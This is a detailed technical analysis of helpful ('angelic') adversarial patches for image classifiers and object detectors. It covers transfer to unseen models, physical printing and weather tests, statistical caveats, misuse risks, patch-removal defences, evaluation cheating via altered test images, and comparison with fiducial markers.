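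The same argument applies to what the angelic results mean for safety. If a patch raises the IoU between a detector's box and a pedestrian from 0.4 to 0.6, a measure with a threshold of 0.5 counts a newly found person, even though the car would probably have braked in either case. Conversely, if a patch turns a complete miss into a rough box with an IoU of 0.3, the measure shows no improvement, although this change might matter most to the pedestrian. For unseen detectors, it would be more informative to count the people who have no overlapping box, with and without the patch.

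### Newer detectors and sharper cameras

The models in these transfer tests are all convolutional networks, which build their output from small neighbouring areas of the image. Some newer detectors, such as RT-DETR, use transformers, which can relate distant parts of an image directly. A pattern that transfers from Faster R-CNN to YOLOv5 may or may not affect these detectors in the same way.

Recent work on adversarial patches gives indirect evidence about transfer to a wider range of models. Cao and colleagues tested their attack on 11 detectors and nine datasets, using gradients from only one detector to make the patch. In the best case, the patch completely hid at least one person in 52% of the images when they tested it on other detectors. A pattern made with one model can therefore substantially affect others, but the effect was far from universal even by this lenient measure. These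 figures describe harm, so they can't show how often a helpful patch would transfer.

Cao and colleagues identify image resolution as another obstacle. Attackers usually optimise patches on images about 600 pixels across, whereas driving datasets use images of 1,200 pixels or more. Pedestrians fill a smaller part of these larger images, and patches made on the smaller images perform poorly on them. To counter this, Cao and colleagues pad some of the training images so that people keep their absolute size in pixels.

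COCO's photographs are also small, usually 640 pixels on the longer side, so angelic patches may have the same problem. A carmaker's system would differ from the source models in both its network and its camera images. Si and colleagues varied the patch's size during training, which may help, but they used COCO's photographs, where a person typically takes up more of the picture than a distant pedestrian does in a car's camera image.

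## Do printed patches help real objects in front of real cameras?

The transfer tests changed the detector, but software still inserted the patch into photographs. With a real patch, the printer, street lighting and camera can all change the pattern that reaches the model. Salman et al., Wang et al. and Si et al. each printed their patches and attached them to real objects. Average accuracy rose by 22 to 30 percentage points across the three tests. But each test used only three or four kinds of object, and software almost certainly added the frost in the video test.

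### Between the file and the camera image

A printer can't reproduce every colour in the file. Saturated colours usually come out duller on paper than on a screen, and printed black still reflects some light. In the four-pixel example, the best patch was pure white beside pure black, (0.5, −0.5), and added 0.7 to the score. If the printer achieves only 70% of that contrast, the patch becomes (0.35, −0.35) and adds 0.49. Lighting then changes the colours again. A shadow can darken half of the pattern, a street lamp can tint it, and glare on glossy paper can hide it altogether.

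Distance removes detail. The number of pixels across a patch that faces the camera is

$$n = \frac{f w}{d}$$

where $w$ is the patch's width, $d$ is its distance and $f$ is the camera's focal length measured in pixels. For a camera with a 90-degree field of view and a picture 1,920 pixels wide, $f$ is 960. A patch 30 cm wide then covers 29 pixels at 10 m but only 6 at 50 m.

Si and colleagues' patches are 16 pixels across, so this camera could record their full detail only within 18 m, a distance that a car at 50 km/h covers in 1.3 seconds. Further away, neighbouring parts of the pattern blend. If the white and black pixels in the example blend into mid-grey, the patch adds nothing to the score. Patterns with large areas of one colour keep their effect at greater distances.

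A flat patch turned 60 degrees away from the camera looks half as wide. A curved object can also hide part of the pattern. If a patch covers 120 degrees of a bottle's circumference, turning the bottle by 60 degrees moves a quarter of the patch out of view. Clothing also folds, and the folds change as the wearer walks.

People who make adversarial patches for printing often account for these effects, as Athalye and colleagues did with their turtle. Thys and colleagues added two penalties to their loss function, one for colours that a printer can't reproduce and one for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

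The three papers on helpful patches describe much less preparation. Salman and colleagues printed the patches from their ImageNet tests unchanged, and none of the papers mentions simulating printing or lighting effects during optimisation. Patches optimised for printing might do better.

### Four household objects

Salman and colleagues used a toy racing car, a toy warplane, a coffee pot and a container of eggnog. They printed the patch for each object's class at 250% scale on an inkjet printer and fixed it to the top of the object with clear tape. They photographed each object with a phone from 18 positions, once with the patch and once without it at each position. A standard ResNet-18 then classified all 144 photographs. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

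| Object | Correct without patch | Correct with patch |
|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 4 of 18 (22%) | 15 of 18 (83%) |
| Eggnog container | 4 of 18 (22%) | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| Coffee pot | 7 of 18 (39%) | 10 of 18 (56%) |
| Warplane | 12 of 18 (67%) | 15 of 18 (83%) |
| All four | 27 of 72 (37.5%) | 48 of 72 (66.7%) |

Accuracy rose for every object, but the racing car accounted for 11 of the 21 additional correct answers. Excluding the car, accuracy rose from 43% to 61%. One caption gives the car's accuracy without a patch as 27% instead of 22%, a difference of about one photograph.

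Each position has a photograph with the patch and one without, so the evidence comes from the positions where the classifier's answer changed. The coffee pot gained three correct answers. In the case most favourable to the patch, three positions changed from wrong to right and none changed from right to wrong. If the patch had no effect and each change was equally likely to go either way, all three would go from wrong to right one time in eight. The same is true of the warplane, so neither result is convincing by itself.

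The racing car's result is much stronger. In the least favourable case that fits the table, 14 positions improved and three got worse, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

Four objects are too few to show which kinds of object benefit. Every object also carried the patch for its own class, so the test can't show whether the classifier recognised the object or only the patch, a problem that also arose with digital patches. Taping the racing car's patch to the coffee pot would have shown how often the classifier gave the patch's class instead of the object's.

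The photographs show that a sticker from an ordinary printer can raise a classifier's accuracy when viewed through a phone camera from many positions. They don't cover fog, snow or long distances.

### Three road signs

Wang and colleagues tested their frames on three signs on a university campus: a speed limit of 20, a no-entry sign, and a sign telling drivers to go straight or left. They designed the frames using a German collection of traffic-sign photographs, then printed the frames on a colour laser printer.

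They photographed each sign bare, with an unadversarial patch and with a defensive patch, under four conditions: normal, snow, changed brightness, and an adversarial patch stuck to the sign. In each condition they photographed the sign from the front, left and right at distances of 0.5, 0.75 and 1 m. That makes nine photographs for each combination of sign, condition and patch, and 324 in total. The table adds up the results for the three signs, so each of its first four rows gives the number of correct answers out of 27.

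| Condition | Bare sign | Unadversarial patch | Defensive patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 16 | 14 | 19 |
| Snow | 14 | 12 | 20 |
| Changed brightness | 13 | 12 | 19 |
| Adversarial patch | 8 | 8 | 17 |
| All conditions (of 108) | 51 | 46 | 75 |

Wang and colleagues' defensive patch raised accuracy from 47.2% on bare signs to 69.4%, a gain of 22.2 percentage points. They report an average improvement of 26.86%, but this is the margin in percentage points over the unadversarial patch, which did slightly worse than no patch.

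The published results for individual signs are much less certain. Each comes from nine photographs, so one photograph changes the accuracy by 11 percentage points. For example, the classifier recognised the straight-or-left sign in snow in three photographs (33%) without the frame and six (67%) with it.

If the frame had no effect and the nine correct answers fell at random among the 18 photographs, a result at least this favourable to the frame would occur 17% of the time. There are 48,620 ways to choose which nine photographs are recognised correctly, and 8,434 of them put six or more among the photographs with a frame.

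The full set of results is more convincing because the defensive patch did better than the bare sign in all 12 combinations of sign and condition, although in half of them the difference was a single photograph. The overall gain was 22 points, with a margin of error of about 13 points if all the photographs are treated as independent. That margin understates the uncertainty about other signs, because the photographs repeatedly show the same three signs and frames.

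It is unclear how much of this tested real weather. The paper says the four conditions "simulate" noise in the real world, but it also presents one picture as a sign in physical snow. Its main text doesn't say whether the snow was real, artificial or drawn by software, or how the brightness changed. If software produced both effects from the normal photographs, only 162 of the 324 images are separate photographs, and the snow results partly repeat the normal ones. The adversarial patch was a real sticker, and that condition showed the largest gain, nine photographs out of 27.

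Even in normal conditions and from no more than a metre away, the classifier recognised only 16 of 27 bare signs. The angles may have made the signs harder to recognise, and so may differences between the campus signs and the German ones in the collection. If those differences mattered, the frame may have helped the classifier with unfamiliar signs as well as with the degradation.

A metre is also much closer than a driver would normally be to a sign. The digital frame took up a fifth of the image, so on a sign 60 cm across including the frame, the frame would be about 3 cm wide. At 30 m, the camera in the earlier example would record it as a line one pixel wide, too thin to show most of its pattern.

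Wang and colleagues tested all the photographs on ResNet, one of their source models, so the test gives no evidence about unseen classifiers. It does partly control for the printing, because the unadversarial patch was also a printed pattern and didn't help. Attaching any colourful pattern to a sign is therefore not enough.

### Filmed cups, people, bottles and laptops

Si and colleagues filmed four categories of object from different angles, with each category filmed in four places. They moved each object along nearly the same path with and without its patch, then divided each video into about 100 frames. The people they filmed did jumping jacks, sat down and stood partly hidden. Some patches on cups and bottles were strongly skewed, and some laptops were in extreme positions.

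As in the digital tests, success meant a confident detection with an accurate box. The table shows the percentage success rate under frost, averaged across the four places, first without a patch and then with one.

| Category | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|
| Cup | 4.9 → 35.7 | 4.4 → 20.5 |
| Person | 57.1 → 74.5 | 35.4 → 56.3 |
| Bottle | 35.0 → 76.3 | 7.7 → 50.9 |
| Laptop | 9.5 → 36.6 | 10.7 → 49.1 |
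| All four | 26.6 → 55.8 | 14.5 → 44.2 |

The average gain is 29.1 points for Faster R-CNN and 29.7 for SSD, in line with the 30% that Si and colleagues report. On clear frames without a patch, the two detectors succeed 96.9% and 81.2% of the time, so the patch recovers a little under half of the performance lost to frost. The gains vary widely between videos: for Faster R-CNN, they range from zero for people in one place, where it already found them in every frame, to 58 points for bottles in another.

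#### Was the frost real?

The frost was almost certainly added digitally. Si and colleagues call it by the same name as the ImageNet-C frost in their digital tests, which software blends over a finished picture to resemble ice on a lens or window. In their conclusion, they also leave to future work whether the patches work under natural changes in conditions.

The videos therefore test printing, lighting, movement and viewing angle physically, but the frost was added digitally afterwards. The software degraded the patch and the object together, as real ice on a windscreen would. But in real winter weather, snow could also stick to the patch, rain could make it shiny, and a dark sky could change its colours.

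The printed patches were also corruption-aware, meaning they were designed for a specific kind of image degradation. A pedestrian wearing a patch on a raincoat can't know in advance which degradation will affect a car's camera. Si and colleagues report no physical results for corruption-agnostic patches, which helped less in the digital tests.

The clear frames avoid both problems because no software altered them. Faster R-CNN had almost no room to improve on these frames, and its average rose by only 0.4 points. SSD's average rose by 6.7 points, from 81.2% to 87.9%. In seven of its 16 comparisons, SSD was right in every frame both with and without the patch. Of the other nine, eight improved and one got worse. Bottles improved most, from 65% to 83%. SSD's gain is smaller than the headline result, but it is the most direct evidence from the videos that a printed patch can help a detector.

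#### Why frames are not separate trials

A hundred frames of one video contain much less information than a hundred separate photographs. At 25 frames a second, a hundred consecutive frames last four seconds. If a shadow falls across a bottle in one frame, or the detector mistakes the bottle for a vase, the same will probably be true in the next frame.

A standard formula for the effective number of independent results is

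$$n_{eff} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

where $n$ is the number of frames and $\rho$ is the correlation between the results of any two of them. If $\rho$ is 0.5, then 100 frames are worth about two independent ones. Even if it is only 0.1, they are worth about nine.

Si and colleagues appear to have scored fewer than 100 frames in some videos. For the cup in the second place, Faster R-CNN's four results are 5.3%, 42.1%, 100% and 89.5%, which match 1, 8, 19 and 17 out of 19 frames. The results for people in the same place are consistent with a total of 48 frames. Scoring a box requires knowing the object's true position, so they may have labelled only some frames.

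Frames from the same video are similar, so it is safer to count each pair of videos, one with the patch and one without, as a single result. This gives each detector 16 results under frost. SSD improved in all 16, while Faster R-CNN improved in 15 and stayed at 100% in the other. The margin of error on the average gain is about 8 points for Faster R-CNN and 9 for SSD, so the improvement is too large and consistent to be caused by counting similar frames separately.

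These 16 results aren't fully independent either. Each category has its own pattern, presumably the same one in all four places, and the same cup or person may appear in more than one place. There is good evidence that the patches helped with these objects, but how far the gain extends to other people, clothes and streets is much less certain. Si and colleagues also used gradients from Faster R-CNN and SSD to make their patches, so the videos don't show whether printed patches help detectors that weren't used to make them.

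In the digital tests, software always resized the patch to match the object's bounding box, so the benefit might have depended on that resizing. In the videos, the printed patches stayed the same size while people did jumping jacks, and the detectors still found more people, so the benefit doesn't depend entirely on resizing. However, Si and colleagues don't separate the results by pose, and the patch's size could still indicate the box's width when someone is standing still.

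### How far can the camera move to the side?

None of the three papers separates its physical results by viewing angle. Si and colleagues report that their patches "performed well across all viewpoints and poses", but they don't say at what angle a patch stops helping. Recent research on adversarial patches has measured the effect of angle more closely.

In *AngleRoCL*, Ji, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied patches that make a detector report a stop sign where there isn't one. Like helpful patches, these have to raise the detector's confidence in a particular class. The researchers used a text-to-image model to generate 50 patches from each of 15 written descriptions. They inserted each patch into a scene digitally and turned it through almost 180 degrees in one-degree steps, producing about 135,000 test images.

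For most descriptions, the detector's confidence was highest when the patch faced the camera and fell as the patch turned away. In one example, patches from an earlier method misled YOLOv5 from the front but not from other angles, both digitally and physically. Ji and colleagues could test fewer angles physically, but the results were similar.

Adding a phrase such as "detectable at multiple angles in all directions" to the description made the patches work over fewer angles. Ji and colleagues instead optimised a new "word", a set of numbers that the text-to-image model uses in the same way as the words in a description. Their loss at viewing angle $\theta$ is

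$$L_\theta = \lambda \max(y - c_\theta, 0)$$

where $c_\theta$ is the detector's confidence in "stop sign", $y$ is a threshold and $\lambda$ is a scaling factor. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and confidence is 0.95 from the front and 0.3 from the side. The front view then has zero loss and the side view has a loss of 0.2λ. The optimisation gains nothing by raising the front view further, so it works on the side view.

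Across several angles, this made the patches 59% more effective in digital tests and 82% more effective in physical ones. These are relative gains, so an 82% improvement would raise a 20% success rate to about 36%.

The same loss could be used to make helpful patches, with the true class in place of "stop sign". Ji and colleagues avoided photographing every angle by using software to distort the patch's image as if it were turned. Unlike a false stop sign, a helpful patch has a real object behind it. If the pattern stops working at a steep angle, the detector may still recognise the object, although the patch still hides part of its surface.

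Another approach is to use different patterns for different views. In *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models*, researchers attached flat screens to a car and switched between several optimised patches according to the camera's position. The patches misled YOLOv2 in up to 90% of video frames filmed from a wide range of angles.

Switching like this requires knowing where the camera is, so a pedestrian approached by several cars can't use it. A coat could instead have separate patterns on its front, back and sleeves, so that each camera sees mainly the pattern facing it. Salman and colleagues' textures cover an object's whole surface, but they tested those textures, and their landing pad, only in a simulator.

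## What can a helpful patch cost, and how can it be misused?

In the tests on real objects, every object carried the patch for its own class. The patch could help in these tests by strengthening the object's own features, or it could act as the label itself, so that the model reports a person wherever it finds the person patch. Most of the possible harm depends on which of these happens, because patches won't always stay on the right objects.

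### Does the patch help the model recognise the object?

In *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2020) give some evidence that the object still matters when an image is altered to help a classifier. They took images that a classifier got wrong and changed each pixel by at most 3% of the brightness scale, trying to make the classifier output a chosen label. With adversarially trained classifiers, they succeeded much more often when the chosen label was the correct one than when it was some other fixed label. This is presumably because the object's features already support the correct label. If the changes worked regardless of the object, every label should be about equally easy to produce.

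The same paper also shows that a rise in accuracy doesn't prove better recognition. Tao and colleagues altered images for a small, untrained network with random weights, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 8.56% to 99.56%. An untrained network can't recognise anything, so the alterations supplied the answers. They changed every pixel and were designed separately for each image, which gives far more freedom than a printed patch allows.

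The design of the patches also suggests that they carry the label themselves. Wang and colleagues first optimise their frame with no object inside it, and their attention maps would look much the same if the classifier were reading the label from the frame. Salman and colleagues paste patches at random positions, so a tiger patch has to work even when it lies on the grass behind the tiger.

Both effects can be present in one patch, and a simple calculation would separate them. Let $s$ be the model's score for the correct class, before the model converts it to a probability. Then compare what the patch adds on the object with what it adds on a blank surface:

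$$I = [s(\text{object, patch}) - s(\text{object, no patch})] - [s(\text{blank, patch}) - s(\text{blank, no patch})]$$

In the four-pixel example, the patch adds 0.7 in both cases and $I$ is zero, so the patch doesn't strengthen the effect of the object's own features. $I$ is always zero for a linear model, but not necessarily for a neural network. If a patch added 3 to the score of a ship and 0.5 to the score of a plain background, $I$ would be 2.5, and most of the benefit would depend on the ship.

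### The test that would settle it

A full test would put the patch in three places where it doesn't normally go. The two readings predict different results in each.

| Where the patch goes | If it strengthens the object's features | If it carries the label |
|---|---|---|
| On a blank surface | The model finds no object | The model reports the patch's class |
| On an object of another class | The model reports the object's class | The model reports the patch's class |
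| On the right object, with its features hidden | The model misses the object | The model reports the patch's class |

A classifier outputs some class even for a blank picture, so the tester would compare how often it outputs "ship" for the same background with and without the ship patch. A detector is simpler to test because any confident "person" box on an empty wall is an error. To hide the object's features, the tester could cover the ship with a grey rectangle and leave the frame in place, or have a person stand behind a parked van with only the patch in view.

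None of the three main papers reports testing a patch on a blank surface or on an object whose features are hidden. In the first stage of training, Wang and colleagues lower a classifier's loss on a frame around a black square, which is close to a blank-surface test. But they don't report how often any classifier gives the finished frame the object's label when the object is missing. Si and colleagues report no test of an angelic patch away from its object.

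It isn't always bad if the patch alone makes a model assign the label. If a van hides most of a pedestrian, it is better for the detector to report a person from the patch alone than to report nothing. A drone operator who prints one landing pad and keeps it on the right roof also faces little risk. Problems arise when copies of the pattern appear elsewhere.

### Empty coats, wrong signs and copied patterns

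If a "person" patch can trigger the label by itself, a raincoat printed with it could accidentally make a detector report a pedestrian when the coat is hanging on a fence, displayed in a shop window or lying on the back seat of a car. A car relying on that detector might then brake hard on a fast road. The APRICOT photographs already show that printed patterns can make detectors report objects that aren't there, although those patterns were designed to do so.

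A different risk with road signs is that a crew might fit a "speed limit 20" frame to the wrong sign, or change the limit and leave the old frame in place. Speed-limit signs differ only in their digits, so the sign itself may give the classifier only slightly more evidence for one limit than for another. A frame that favours 20 could then be enough to make the classifier answer 20. Wang and colleagues included a 20 sign in their campus test but did not try its frame on other signs.

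Somebody could also do this on purpose by photographing a frame, printing a copy and fixing it to a no-entry sign. The copy would then be a targeted adversarial patch, with "speed limit 20" as the label $\hat{y}$ in Brown and colleagues' formula, even though the same pattern helps models recognise the original sign.

A copied frame would probably be less effective than a patch made for the attack, because attackers optimise their patterns over photographs of many kinds of object, while helpful patches are optimised only over photographs of the kind they are meant to identify. A defender of helpful patches can fairly argue that a skilled attacker already has something better and an unskilled one can steal the sign. However, copying a frame requires no gradients or knowledge of machine learning, and if the highway authority has adapted its frame to several models and to outdoor printing, it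 has already done the difficult part of the attack.

Accidental false detections may have a technical remedy. The algorithm could also optimise the patch on images where it should have no effect:

$$\min_p \; L(f(A(p, x)), y) + \lambda L(f(A(p, x')), y')$$

Here $x$ shows the right object and $x'$ shows a different one with its own correct label $y'$. For a detector, $x'$ could be an empty coat, where the correct output is no box. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer false detections and probably a less helpful patch. None of the three main papers includes a term like this, so the size of the trade-off is unknown.

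### Accuracy in clear conditions

People who wore a patch for protection in fog would also wear it in clear weather. Suppose that 5% of journeys are in fog, and that a patch raises detection from 50% to 75% in fog but lowers it from 97% to 95% in clear weather. The overall detection rate would gain 1.25 percentage points from the foggy journeys and lose 1.9 from the clear ones, so the patch would lower it by 0.65 points.

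For source models, detection on clear frames got worse in only 2 of 32 comparisons in Si and colleagues' videos. Frames from the same video are so similar that neither drop is good evidence of harm.

But a patch can harm even a model whose gradients were used to make it. When Wang and colleagues made unadversarial patches with four classifiers, accuracy on clear images fell for three of them. VGG dropped from 92.67% to 88.57% and ShuffleNet from 93.65% to 82.00%, and MobileNet lost even more. Their own defensive frames raised accuracy on clear images for all four. Someone who owns the model can test for this and discard a bad patch, but a pedestrian can't test an unseen model. Frames made with a single classifier nearly always made unseen classifiers less accurate.

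### People nearby without a patch

Si and colleagues say that their patches don't reduce performance on average, including for other objects in the scene. They also say that tests in more realistic scenes are still needed to check whether the patches interfere with detecting pedestrians who don't wear them.

A detector's average detection rate can rise even when people without patches become less likely to be detected. Suppose a detector finds 50 of 100 people in fog. Half of the 100 then put on patches, and the detector finds 70% of those with a patch and 40% of those without. It now finds 55 people in total, although those without patches are worse off than before.

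This could happen, for example, through a standard step in many detectors. To avoid reporting the same person twice, the software deletes any box that overlaps too much with a more confident box of the same class, typically at an IoU of around 0.5. If two people stand close together, their same-sized boxes might each be 100 pixels wide and offset sideways by 30 pixels. The IoU is then 70/130, or 0.54, so the detector keeps only one box.

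Without patches, the box around the first person has a confidence of 0.6 and the box around the second 0.4, and the software keeps the first. If a patch raises the second person's confidence to 0.9, the software keeps the second box and deletes the first, so the detector still finds one person but now misses the one without the patch. A car would probably brake for the pair in either case, so this may matter little while the two stay together. It would matter more if the first person then stepped into the road.

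Si and colleagues' test with patches on only some objects could settle the question if they reported results for the unpatched objects separately. They would need to compare the same unpatched people in two versions of each scene, one where their neighbours have patches and one where nobody does.

### What human drivers see

A road sign has to work for people as well as for software. Wang and colleagues put their pattern in a frame partly to keep the sign itself visible. They also suggest applying their method to clothes, camouflage and coatings, which could cover much more of the object.

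Even a frame may make a sign harder for drivers to recognise, because they use its outline and border as well as its symbol. A multicoloured pattern just outside a red ring, for example, could make the ring harder to pick out. On clothing, a patch in the middle of the chest takes up space that reflective material might otherwise fill. None of the three main papers tested people, so there is no evidence on how quickly drivers read a framed sign or notice a patterned coat.

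This may be one of the easier problems to solve. A designer could restrict the pattern's colours, match the frame's shape to the sign's, and put reflective strips elsewhere on the coat. Measuring drivers' reading times with and without the frame would be a small experiment compared with testing a detector on public roads.

### The pattern stays the same while attackers and models change

Once a frame is on a sign, an attacker can photograph it and plan around it. With $\delta$ for the fixed frame, the attacker would look for the sticker $q$ that does most damage to the framed sign:

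$$\hat{q} = \arg\max_q \; \mathbb{E}_x\left[L(f(A(q, x \oplus \delta)), y)\right]$$

If a road sign has a helpful frame printed around it, an attacker can compute an adversarial patch against it in the usual way, using training photographs that all include the frame. To respond, the highway authority would have to print a new frame. The attacker could also paint over the frame or cover part of it.

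Wang and colleagues found that their frames raised average accuracy under adversarial patches from 41% to 61%. They don't say that the attacker took the frames into account. If it didn't, the frames could help less against an attacker that did. Their study of the decision boundary comes closer to testing this, because the algorithm attacked images that already had frames. It generally needed more steps to change the prediction, so the frames made the attack harder, but a determined attacker might still succeed.

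Developers also change their models. A carmaker may replace a detector several times during the life of a patched raincoat, and each new detector could be one the patch wasn't trained on. The patch could then stop helping or even make detection worse, and the coat's owner would get no warning.

How often this would happen is unknown, since none of the three main papers tested a patch on a later version of the same model. Wang and colleagues' frames still gave large gains on classifiers that had been through adversarial training, which changes a model's weights substantially. This would be encouraging evidence that a patch can survive an update if they used their existing frames, but not if they made new ones for the retrained classifiers, and they don't say which they did.

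To keep old patches working, a developer could test each new model on them before release. Salman and colleagues also suggest that extra variation during the model's training could make the object and model work better together. Both remedies need the developer's cooperation, which a drone operator can easily arrange but a pedestrian would find very hard to get.

### Who should carry the burden?

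Angelic patches leave the person at risk to make up for a weakness in somebody else's product. Si and colleagues reply that people already wear bright or reflective clothing so that human drivers notice them, and describe the patch as the equivalent for self-driving cars.

The comparison with reflective strips is reasonable up to a point, but a company can retrain its detector, add a sensor or slow the car down in fog, whereas nobody can redesign the human eye. The company also chose to put the car on the road. Reflective strips return light to any driver with headlights, while how well an optimised pattern works depends on the detector, so pedestrians might in principle need to know which cars are on the street to choose a suitable pattern.

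If these patches became common, people might also be expected to wear them. After a collision, an insurer might ask why the victim wasn't wearing one. Children, visitors and people who can't afford a patched coat would be the least likely to have one. If developers began to count on patches, they might put less work into detecting people without them.

The strongest reply is that the patch is for people who can't wait for developers to fix the problem. A cyclist riding home in fog tonight can't make carmakers improve their detectors, so a patch that raised the chance of detection would be worth having even if carmakers should have made it unnecessary. Refusing to offer the patch wouldn't improve the detectors either. But this reply only works if the patch helps with models it wasn't designed for, and the evidence for that is still limited.

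The objection is much weaker for equipment that an organisation owns. Si and colleagues also propose patches for signs, traffic cones, barriers and other vehicles. A highway authority or a company would pay for these patches, maintain them and take responsibility for them, and pedestrians would not have to change what they wear.

### Defences that look for patches

Developers can defend against adversarial patches with software that removes strange patterns from an image before the model processes it. A helpful patch may look just as strange, so the software may remove it too.

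Adversarial patches tend to have a lot of texture and to look unlike natural images. *PatchZero* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) uses these traits to find suspicious pixels, then repaints them with average pixel values. *PAD* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead looks for areas that have no meaningful connection with their surroundings and differ in image quality from the rest of the picture. It needs no examples of attacks and works with any trained detector.

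These descriptions could easily fit a helpful patch, because its maker uses nearly the same optimisation, starts from noise or a plain shape, and then adds the result to a visually unrelated object. Software can't use these signs to determine whether the pattern raises or lowers the model's accuracy.

The damage would depend on where the patch is. If the software repainted a frame around a road sign, the sign would still be visible and the classifier would do roughly as well as with no frame. On a person, the repainted area would be a plain square in the middle of the body, covering up to a quarter of the bounding box. The wearer would lose the pattern's benefit and part of their body would still be hidden, which could make them harder to detect than in an ordinary coat, as with the random-noise patches that Thys and colleagues tested.

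No one appears to have published a test of a patch-removing defence on a helpful patch. Xu and colleagues report little loss of accuracy on benign inputs, but they used standard image and video collections, which don't include helpful patches such as angelic raincoats. Wang and colleagues say they compared their frames with a defence that masks adversarial patches, and refer readers to their supplement for details, but the supplement they posted is a copy of the submitted paper and doesn't include the result. They may also have tested the two methods separately, without running the defence on an image with a frame.

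Another approach looks for a patch's effects instead of its appearance. In *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023), the defender's software adds its own patterns to the camera image. One, called a canary, is something the detector should normally recognise, so a failure to detect it suggests an attack. The other, called a woodpecker, is meant to disrupt any adversarial patch present. A helpful patch might not affect detection of the canary, since it isn't designed to make objects disappear. The woodpecker could be more of a problem if it disrupted the helpful patch and the software treated the change as a sign of an attack.

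The physical test in *Fight Fire with Fire* can't show whether this would happen, because it measured false alarms only in scenes without any patch. It used 1,960 photographs of people holding adversarial patches and 1,960 photographs without patches. The canary caused some false alarms when a complex background made the canary hard to recognise.

*The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) says that a shortage of patch datasets significantly limits the development of defences, and reports that patches combined with natural noise harm networks more than either does alone. A dataset of helpful patches, adversarial patches and plain printed squares, each photographed in good and bad weather, would show whether a defence can tell the three apart.

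Developers might instead keep a list of approved patterns that the software must not remove. That would protect the raincoat's pattern, but an attacker could put a copy of an approved "person" pattern on a wall, and the software would leave it there. A detector could also process each image twice, with and without the suspicious area, and keep every box from both versions. It would then detect the people a helpful patch reveals and some of those an adversarial patch hides. This would double the computing and produce more false boxes, including any caused by the helpful patch itself.

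### Hiding a model's errors from its evaluators

Before a company puts a model into use, it normally tests the model on new images. Tao and colleagues describe how somebody could cheat on this test by slightly altering images that the model gets wrong so that it gets them right. They call the altered images hypocritical examples. The evaluator sees a high score, approves the model, and discovers the errors only when the model is used on unaltered images.

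In one scenario, an autonomous car has to pass a test on a fixed route to get a permit. A person disguised as a road cleaner makes small changes to a stop sign on the route. The car recognises the sign and passes the test, but later fails to recognise unaltered signs.

To show how many errors a false friend could hide, Tao and colleagues deliberately trained bad classifiers. One, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 images with random labels, did no better than guessing. The table compares it with three better classifiers. The last column is the share of each classifier's errors that the altered images conceal, calculated from the other two columns.

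| ResNet-18 classifier | Accuracy on ordinary images (%) | Accuracy on altered images (%) | Errors hidden (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 9.8 | 100.0 | 100 |
| Ordinary training | 94.4 | 100.0 | 100 |
| Adversarial training | 84.1 | 96.9 | 81 |
| TRADES | 81.1 | 95.2 | 75 |

If $r$ is the true error rate and $h$ the share of errors that the alterations hide, the evaluator sees an accuracy of

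$$1 - (1 - h)r.$$

With adversarial training, $r$ is 15.9% and $h$ is 81%, so the evaluator sees an error rate of about 3%. Adversarial training teaches a classifier to resist changes that cause errors, and there is no particular reason for this to stop changes that correct them. TRADES is a variant that penalises any shift in the classifier's output when the image changes slightly, including shifts towards the correct answer. It did somewhat better on CIFAR-10, but three quarters of the errors could still be hidden.

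Tao and colleagues also designed a training method specifically to counter this kind of help. It balanced ordinary accuracy and hidden errors better than TRADES did, but it did not remove the risk. With another type of network, they could guarantee that, for nearly half of the errors, no alteration within the permitted size would hide them.

These were tiny changes to every pixel of each digital image, made using the classifier's own gradients. A printed frame is much less powerful and an examiner can see it, but it could still mislead an evaluator without anyone intending to cheat. Wang and colleagues propose their frames for cities where it often snows. If a carmaker tested its software in a city with framed signs, the frames would help its score, and the same software could do worse in a snowy town without them.

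Tao and colleagues themselves raise a good reply, which is that a "true friend" would help the model consistently after it goes into use. They cite Salman and colleagues' and Pestana and colleagues' objects as work in this direction. A helpful patch makes a test misleading only when it is present in the test and missing later. If every landing pad that a drone will ever use has the optimised pattern, a test on that pattern correctly shows how the drone will perform.

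Evaluators can guard against this by testing every model with and without patches and reporting both results. In Si and colleagues' frost videos, Faster R-CNN succeeded 55.8% of the time with patches and 26.6% without them. Reporting only the first figure would be accurate for people who wear the patch but would hide how often the detector misses everyone else.

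## When is a patch a better choice than a marker, a retrained model or a pattern added in software?

The object's owner does the work of adding a helpful patch, while other remedies require work from the model's owner or from whoever runs the camera and its software.

| Option | Who has to act | What they need | Failures it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful patch | Object's owner | Gradients from the model or similar ones | Bad weather, difficult angles, some attacks |
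| Fiducial marker | Object's owner and camera operator | Matching marker software | Mistaken identity, inexact position |
| Retraining | Model's owner | The weights and suitable labelled images | Conditions that the images represent |
| Border added in software | Camera operator | The model's gradients and simulated attacks | Patches that hide people |
| Canary or woodpecker | Camera operator | The model's gradients and sample attacks | Adversarial patches |
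| Reflective clothing | Wearer | Nothing | Human drivers who miss people in the dark |

Only the patch and the clothing are open to someone with no influence over the camera or the model.

### Markers that come with their own software

A fiducial marker is a fixed pattern that dedicated software can find and read. AprilTags, which are common in robotics, look like coarse QR codes. In the widely used 36h11 family, each tag has a black border around a grid of six by six cells, so it carries 36 bits. The software reads a tag in five steps:

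1. It searches the image for four-sided outlines where a dark area meets a light one.
2. From the four corners, it works out how perspective has distorted the square.
3. It measures the brightness at the centre of each cell and decides whether the cell is black or white.
4. It compares the 36 bits, in all four rotations, with a list of 587 valid codes.
5. If it knows the tag's real size and the camera's focal length, it calculates the tag's distance and orientation.

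Any two codes in the family differ in at least 11 cells. If glare or dirt changes up to five cells, the result is still closer to the right code than to any other, and the software could correct it. But correcting more errors also means accepting more patterns that aren't tags. If the software tolerates $k$ wrong cells, the chance that a random grid passes as a tag is

$$\frac{4 \times 587 \times \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{36}{i}}{2^{36}}.$$

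The chance that a random 36-bit pattern is read as a valid AprilTag 36h11 marker is about 1 in 29 million with no corrected bits, 1 in 44,000 with up to two and 1 in 66 with up to five. An operator can therefore choose a tolerable rate of false readings before printing anything. There is no equivalent calculation for helpful patches, so an operator has to test how often an empty coat with a "person" patch triggers a detection.

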